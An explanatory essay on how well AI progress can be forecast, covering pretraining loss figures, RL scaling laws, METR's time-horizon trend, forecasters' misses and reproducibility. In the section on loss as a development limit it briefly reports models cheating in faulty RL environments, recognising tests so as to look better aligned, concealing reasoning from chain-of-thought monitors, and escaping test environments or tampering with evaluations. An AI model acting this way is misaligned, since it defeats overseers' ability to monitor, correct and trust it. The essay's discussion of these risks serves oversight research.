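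The study is more careful than most research on emergence, and Howe lists his failed predictions along with the successful ones. It is also small. He ran it alone on a single consumer graphics card, it covers one ability, and the preregistrations are entries in his own repository. There were no false alarms in the 33 runs where the ability could not form, but that is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

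Howe acknowledges several obstacles to using his method on a frontier model. His alarm depends on knowing what forms before the ability does, and nobody knows this for most of the abilities that worry people. A company trains a frontier model once, so it has no similar runs from which to learn the timing, and no matching runs in which the ability cannot form. It could make runs of the second kind at a smaller scale by removing the relevant data, which Howe thinks is the part of his method most worth copying. Changing the training recipe can make the calibration inaccurate, and he can't explain why the alarm comes at 84%. Even a perfect alarm would sound only after training had begun, so it could help a company decide whether to stop a run but not whether to start one.

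### Abilities nobody has thought to test

All these methods need somebody to name the ability first. Ruan and colleagues' curve predicts Persian question-answering because someone wrote a test of it, and Howe's alarm monitors for copying because other researchers had already worked out the mechanism. Three sums capture nearly all the differences between models on eight benchmarks that people chose. This suggests that a new test will mostly measure something familiar, but an ability unlike those the benchmarks measure would not show up in the sums.

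Wei and colleagues suggested looking for the next new abilities among tasks at which the best models still fail. In 2022, BIG-Bench had dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. This method can identify only abilities that someone has thought to test.

Ganguli and colleagues described a problem separate from sudden jumps in ability. A model accepts any text as input, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone writes the right request. In one of their experiments, language models became better simple recommendation systems as they grew, with little effort and very little task-specific training data. In another, they asked models to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. They chose this task because they thought nobody should use a language model for it, and a developer would have had no reason to test it before release.

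The third example came from AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players soon worked out how to steer it to any topic they liked, which gave them access to GPT-3's other abilities.

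## What the loss figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 show

### Matching losses to abilities

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki partly answered Branwen's question about which losses bring which abilities. His post on OpenAI's website charts the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 and links some of the figures to what the models could do. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and OpenAI built the first ChatGPT on it. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out its working before answering, and OpenAI trained later models to do this deliberately. Below 0.8, models gained what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a loss of about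 0.76.

The typical probability that each model gives to the correct next token rises from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the mathematics model. A reader could not tell from these figures that the last model would solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not at all clear beforehand that the abilities would appear at these particular losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted where on the chart each ability would appear.

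The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining. He says it would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the text they were trained on. Newer models could have a milder form of the same problem, because adding more code to the training data lowers loss on code by more than it improves the model in general.

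Pachocki doesn't know which new abilities will come at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability would reach about 50%, and he says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Two of his other expectations are easier to check. He thinks the main methods of auditing a model's alignment will work less well, and models will more often recognise when they are being tested or trained. Researchers already measure how often models recognise tests, so they could show that he was wrong about that.

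It is also unclear how much of the leap in mathematics came from the lower loss. Mowshowitz believes Pachocki's account of what happened but points out that almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. The mathematics model probably differed from its predecessor in its RL stage as well as its pretraining. A cleaner test would put two base models with different losses through the same RL stage and then give them the same problems.

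### The acceleration in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have needed almost three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70, and at the later rate it would need less than five months.

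The first line averages two very different periods. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss dropped by 0.08, about as much as the line falls in three and a half years. The loss then barely changed. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss, and that the steady fall resumed with GPT-5.3.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computers, and less to AI doing the research, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's latest models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but says it's possible because the test text is small.

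A change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, could also have distorted the curve. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for it. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a loss of about 0.95 instead of 0.90, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. This could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the acceleration in 2026 would then be less than sevenfold. It would still be large, because the curve stayed flat long after the switch.

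Pachocki had hoped that companies would compare their losses, and Microsoft soon did. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and measured a loss of 0.819, close to the loss of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that others report bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes and so doesn't depend on the tokenizer. If a token of code averages four bytes, a loss of 0.90 is about 0.32 bits per byte.

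### Equal losses and unequal scores

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), it runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shape of its curve with OpenAI's but not the height.

Kaplan's main argument rests on OpenAI's figures. He set them beside each model's score on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. IT之家 reports the numbers:

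| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets, in Anthropic's units | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, went through a long RL stage that taught them to work through problems step by step. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss changed by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points. On Epoch's public scale, a 22-point gain would lift a model from 10% to about 39% on WeirdML and from 10% to about 92% on ARC-AGI. These figures are rough because Anthropic's scale is slightly different, but the gain is large on either scale.

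OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without the long reasoning training it had given o1, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher. Lower loss went with more ability when the later training was roughly similar, as Pachocki's argument requires. But o3 gained more than twice as much with no real change in loss. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model is likely to be able to do, not the most. All four OpenAI models fit that conclusion, but four models are a weak test.

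According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-4.5 was widely seen as disappointing, and Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI thought it worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch estimates that OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Many people concluded that scaling up pretraining had stopped working. Others attributed the drop to a chip shortage and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models, and expected pretraining compute to grow again. The fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 supports the second group, at least on whether pretraining could still improve.

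Kaplan scored OpenAI's models on an index made by his own company, Anthropic, and outsiders can't recalculate it. The index is a version of Epoch AI's and uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link Epoch's data to Anthropic's benchmarks, so comparisons between Claude and GPT models are less certain than comparisons among the GPT models.

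Public data support the same conclusion, however. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time, so a forecast of general ability based on that loss alone would have predicted that progress would stall.

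Pachocki had already acknowledged four weaknesses of loss as a measure. One is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. Another is that the lowest achievable loss is unknown. As models approach that floor, he expects smaller and smaller reductions in loss to bring larger and larger gains in ability. If he is right, the relationship between loss and ability will change just where forecasters most need to rely on it.

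### Scaling laws for the RL stage

If the RL stage contributes this much, forecasters need a law for it too. Khatri and colleagues proposed one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They complained that without one, researchers could judge a new RL method only by running it at large scale, which most universities can't afford. Their law, written here with the model's starting score included, is

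R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of problems the model solves after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the share it solved before RL. A is the ceiling R approaches. M is the compute at which R has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply R rises around M. On a logarithmic scale of compute, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again near A.

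Khatri and colleagues designed a training recipe, ScaleRL, to follow the curve closely. When they fitted the curve to only the early part of a run, it predicted the final score closely. They also found that a method which looks better on a small budget can be worse on a large one. Researchers who choose a method from short runs will therefore sometimes choose the wrong one, as Kaplan's group once chose the wrong balance of model size and data.

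Few researchers have enough compute to reach the ceiling, so several groups use a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two laws, and both fitted the data almost perfectly. Both also forecast mathematics scores very reliably at up to twice the compute used for fitting. Forecasts for coding and planning varied more because RL training on those tasks is noisier.

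An invented example shows why forecasts get harder beyond that. Suppose that a model solves 20% of problems before the RL stage, that its ceiling is 60%, that M is 100 units of compute, and that B is 1. A researcher who has data only up to 200 units could draw a straight line through them:

| RL compute | S-shaped law | Same gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
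| 200 | 47% | 47% |
| 400 | 52% | 53% |
| 800 | 56% | 60% |
| 3,200 | 59% | 73% |

The laws' predictions differ by about one point at twice the compute and by 14 points at 16 times the compute, where the straight line is above the ceiling. Fits to pretraining loss have a similar problem, but researchers can extrapolate them much further, as Marin did with Delphi and OpenAI did with GPT-4.

Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and settings, such as the training step size, follow power laws in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues asked the same question about pretraining, and a similar result for the RL stage of language models would help developers decide how to allocate their compute. But there is little earlier work to build on, and a company could not use any of these laws to predict what else a model will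 learn while it trains on mathematics or coding.

### How much compute Anthropic uses

Kaplan and his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish also said on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and several used much less compute than that limit. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's compute, and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms.

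Anyone who used outside estimates to relate Claude's abilities to compute therefore overestimated the models' compute and underestimated how much ability Anthropic gets from each operation. The disclosure covers only one company and gives an upper limit, not the compute of any particular model, so nobody can use it to fit a scaling law. Still, it helps explain why forecasts based on compute alone go wrong, since a company can improve its models quickly without making its training runs much larger. McCandlish expects more of this as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, though Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research.

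The figure matters in practice because lawmakers have used 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, it called that threshold a starting point. McCandlish now says that a rule based on it alone would miss some capable models, and that it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals and that the lower threshold could therefore affect it more than most. Outsiders can't verify that, but Anthropic is asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models.

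Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned nearly two years earlier that laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were largely based on the assumption that AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs. He pointed out that companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before answering.

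### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki published his figures to support a proposal that companies agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not go beyond it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. His example of such a standard is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He worries that AI could soon do for pretraining research what it has done for mathematics, perhaps as early as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring work would not keep up. Loss appeals to him partly because it measures progress the same way whether people or AI systems do the research.

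Kaplan supports coordination and says he is eager to work on shared measures, but he thinks a limit on loss alone would fail. His first reason, shown in the table, is that a limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but allowed o3, which scored 149.

His second reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese press report, explains that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Pachocki's remark about GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggests one way to do this. A company could leave code out of pretraining, which would raise the model's loss on code, and teach it to program later. Testing on several kinds of text would make this manipulation harder.

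Third, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and more RL, which he thinks is more likely to make models misaligned. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model in a faulty environment can earn a high score without doing the task properly and may learn to cheat.

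Anthropic's recent system cards offer some support. The company's automated misalignment score, for which lower is better, falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. These are only four models, and they differ in more than the size of their base models. Kaplan himself warns that more capable models are more aware of being tested, which could make them look better aligned than they are.

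Kaplan also concedes, in Pachocki's favor, that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought when told to. Monitors that read the reasoning would then miss more. He replies that developers can strengthen the monitoring models too, and that these could still catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as breaking out of a test environment or tampering with an evaluation.

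The two scientists therefore disagree mainly about where the danger comes from. Pachocki worries most about what emerges unplanned during pretraining, and Kaplan about what RL does to a model's behaviour. Researchers can test the claim about RL. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research, introduces a way to calculate how strongly different training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper notes that people have mostly argued about this without numbers until now.

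Other commentators were more favourable to loss. One METR employee, speaking for himself, said that a limit on loss would be much better than one on compute, since much of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently. The disclosure of Claude's compute soon strengthened his case. Mowshowitz thought that loss left out at least half of what mattered but was still very useful. He called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why they were a poor measure, and Kaplan eventually did both.

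Instead of a single limit, Kaplan proposes tracking a capability index measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. He also supports Amodei's idea that a company should wait for a set period before using a new model to develop stronger ones. Anthropic had just postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Companies would keep working during any pause, though, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Kaplan's point that they could use the time to find better training methods.

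Kaplan's index is also a flawed basis for a limit, because a company can measure it only once the model exists, and the scaling laws for the RL stage are not yet good enough to forecast it from much smaller runs. A company can forecast loss before training begins. If it had promised not to go below a loss of 0.70, it could tell from its small models that a planned run would probably break the promise, and cancel the run.

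## How well forecasts of AI progress have done

Forecasters can also ignore how models are trained and simply extend a past trend. They plot the best models' scores against their release dates, draw a line through the points and read off where it will be in a year. Outsiders can do this without knowing a company's compute or training recipe. But forecasters who don't know why a trend holds can't tell when it is about to change.

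### The length of task a model can do

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark automatically. It pays professionals to do most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then has each model try each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

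success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and α sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's index uses the same curve, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. If α is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model would complete 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. METR also publishes the horizon at 80% success, which would be 3 hours for this model.

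METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes about half the time. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 12 hours. Nor does it mean that a model can do a day and a half of a professional's job. The people METR timed came to each task with no background, like new hires, and most real jobs involve other people and results that can't be scored automatically. The success rate is also an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

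METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the estimates in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The long-run figure stayed the same, but growth in recent years came out faster. A forecaster who started from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes in that revision, would get very different answers depending on which models the trend included:

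| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 91 hours |

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's error range for Opus 4.5 was about 2.8 to 12.2 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. METR can estimate a horizon precisely only if the model fails enough tasks, and its hardest tasks take people about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or fewer could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 hours or to 20.

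Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays testers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a month-long task would cost at least $8,000, and METR might not find anyone willing to do it. In the January set, it timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

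Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR relied on a very small, biased sample of testers. A biased sample would affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical gap between two testers would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which moves a forecast date by about five months at a doubling time of 131 days. It also remains untested whether METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks. If they did, the human times for those tasks are too short, and the true growth is faster than the chart suggests.

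METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse at work that needs judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

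### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Forecasters could also extend the trend in the AECI, Anthropic's own index. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above the line, a level the old trend would have reached about five months later. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error.

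Either the pace had changed or one model had jumped ahead. Anthropic's estimates of the new pace depended heavily on where it placed the break in the trend. Growth was 1.86 times as fast as before with a break at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times as fast with a break at Opus 4.6, though the latter estimate rests on only two months of progress. Mythos was reportedly also a new, larger class of model, and a single increase in size could raise the score without changing the pace. Opus 4.7 is only weak evidence for that explanation, because Anthropic had little time to use Mythos in building it.

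By November a change of pace looked more likely. METR's investigation inside Anthropic found that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate covers unreleased models, and outside forecasters didn't have that data to help them decide whether the pace had changed. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change.

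### Epoch AI's test for a speed-up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined whether progress had sped up across the industry. It used four measures: Epoch AI's own capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML.

A flexible enough curve will fit almost any past trend, so Epoch AI judged its curves by how well they predicted scores it had held back. It tested eight, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the scores of early AI models, measured the errors on later ones, then added another AI model to the fit and repeated this. Its main measure was the typical error over the next six months.

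On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't say exactly how fast progress had become. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not focused on in RL training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

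The test is careful, but it explains the speed-up in hindsight. Forecasters in the spring of 2024 could not have drawn the trend line for reasoning models, because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until that September. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

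If RL caused the speed-up, limits on compute could end it. *METR Time Horizons*, written when horizons were growing about tenfold a year, forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of companies' compute and they can no longer increase RL compute much faster than their total compute. Because the forecast gives a reason for the slowdown as well as a date, researchers would learn something if it failed.

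### Who missed, and by how much

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The table gives the main results from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
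| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
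| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described, but it underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

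One of Todd's largest errors was in mathematics, where he had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### Errors in one direction

Random errors would be too high about as often as too low, so forecasting errors that fall mostly on one side suggest a shared mistake. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between it and the long-run trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, describes a similar choice. Early in 2026 the long-run trend pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours, with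 a range of 15 to 40, in case the recent, faster growth continued. Within weeks METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and her forecast already looked too low.

AI progress is easier to predict when forecasters share a mistake than when their errors are scattered, because they can correct for a shared one. Todd says that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his assumptions at the end of 2025. However, the correction works only while the error stays about the same size, and the error can grow if the pace of progress keeps changing. By the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups had spent nine months raising their expectations of AI's impact. If progress slows, they could start to overestimate it.

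The six misses are also weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because many of them probably have the same cause, the speed-up that came with reasoning models. Forecasters also tend to ask about benchmarks, which companies train their models to do well on.

Forecasts based on benchmarks can overestimate how well AI does real work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports how often its agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Putting these figures into METR's formula, with the geometric midpoint of each band as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, slower than METR's recent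 trend but faster than its long-run one.

At 80% success, the same calculation gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, hardly any growth. These figures are rough, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours, and researchers may give agents harder work as they improve. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives similar figures, putting the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extending the benchmark trend gives estimates 33 and 41 times higher. Someone who needs agents to be reliable has seen much less progress this year than METR's chart suggests.

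### Linear or exponential?

Todd's second mistake was to treat every percentage point on a benchmark as an equal step. He now says that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that the problem is more basic, because capability has no natural unit. Temperature has one, so 20°C to 30°C is the same increase as 30°C to 40°C. AI has several scales that put models in roughly the same order but give different distances between them. Progress looks nearly linear on Epoch AI's index and exponential on METR's chart, and Lewis thinks these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

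He found that on METR's tasks, each rise of about 6 percentage points in the share completed goes with one doubling of the horizon. Five invented models show the effect:

| Model | Share of tasks completed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 hour |
| B | 46% | 2 hours |
| C | 52% | 4 hours |
| D | 58% | 8 hours |
| E | 64% | 16 hours |

Each model is 6 points better than the last by share of tasks, so progress on that measure is steady. By horizon, the step from D to E adds 8 hours, as much as all progress from zero to D. Lewis gives the real example of Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, which had one of about 12. Measured in hours, a minor new version was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, which few people would believe.

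Lewis suspects that the exponential curve has more to do with people than with AI, because the time a person needs rises steeply with a task's difficulty. He might need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer quickly, but that wouldn't make the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. METR's defenders can reply that employers pay for work by the hour, so time may be the right unit for economic value, if not for intelligence.

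Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship was nearly linear, which supports METR's method for recent models.

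AI progress can be forecast without a unit. "Model E will complete 64% of the tasks by December" and "Model E will have a 16-hour horizon by December" are the same forecast, and it could prove wrong. The scale matters when extrapolating a trend. Repeating E's last gain of 6 points gives a score of 70%, or a 32-hour horizon, but repeating the same gain measured as 8 hours gives a 24-hour horizon. A claim that progress is accelerating also depends on the scale, so it means little unless the scale is stated.

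This weakens Epoch AI's finding somewhat. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, and that they separate similar models more sharply than older ones did. METR's collection has a similar shift from very short tasks to longer ones. Steady progress could therefore seem to speed up on both measures at about the same time. Epoch AI had dated the acceleration to April 2024 on its index and October 2024 on METR's horizon. Lewis calls his explanation far from conclusive, and it can't explain why companies earned more revenue than forecasters expected, because revenue is measured in dollars, which are a natural unit.

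### Speed-up or plateau

The forecasting question with the most at stake is whether AI will speed up its own development until it far surpasses people, or stall before then. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET in January 2026, reports on a workshop about this question. Jang's *Underdetermination at the frontier* quotes the report's finding that it will be hard to use evidence to decide between the two views in advance, because people on each side can explain away results that seem to contradict their view. If models struggle with a mouse and keyboard, people who expect fast progress can blame the software that connects them. If models automate more and more research tasks, people who expect a plateau can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to define and check.

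OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code for running finished models. The lower success rate could be the next to rise or an early sign that progress will stall, so the results are consistent with both views.

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, and Jang compares it with two puzzles in astronomy. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. He later explained Mercury's odd orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, which was equally reasonable at the time, but Vulcan didn't exist and Newton's theory was at fault.

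Both camps could make more predictions that can be proved wrong. *AI 2027* put dates and figures on its scenario, so Todd could score it. People who expect a plateau could name the research tasks they expect agents to still fail at in a year. Even so, Jang warns that decisive evidence may come too late for governments to prepare.

CSET's report suggests indicators to watch, including AI performance on long, messy tasks, how companies divide their research spending, whom they employ, and how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they release. Outsiders can measure how released models perform on such tasks, but they depend on the companies for most of the other information.

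## Whether outsiders can check the results

### A run that nobody repeats

Companies' claims about their own training are the hardest for outsiders to check, because nobody else can repeat the training, partly due to its cost. Using 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic's upper limit for most of its 2026 models, would take 10,000 chips about 116 days if each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second. Renting the chips at $2 each per hour would cost about $56 million, not counting the smaller experiments the company ran to find its recipe.

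A government could pay that, though a university couldn't, but it wouldn't know what to run, because companies treat the data, the network's design and the settings as trade secrets. In April 2025, Anthropic asked a federal court in California to seal parts of the transcript of a hearing about datasets, saying they contained "highly confidential" business information (Anthropic, 2025).

The companies rarely repeat a full run themselves, so they don't know how much of a result is due to chance. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) gave BERT, an early language model from Google, the same further training 100 times, varying only the random choices. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 versions scored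 between 83.6% and 84.8%. Another test swapped subject and object, for example by asking whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Scores on that test ranged from 0% to 66%.

BERT is tiny by today's standards, and an average such as pretraining loss must vary much less between runs, since Marin forecast one to within 0.2%. Variation between runs is a greater danger for claims about particular behaviour, such as that a new training method made a model more honest. The error margins that companies publish don't cover this variation. Anthropic's margin of error for Mythos 5 on its capability index describes how precisely the benchmarks place that one model, and a second run of the same recipe might have scored differently. Cosmologists also have only one universe to observe, but unlike AI developers, they have a theory from which they can calculate how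 far chance could have shifted each measurement.

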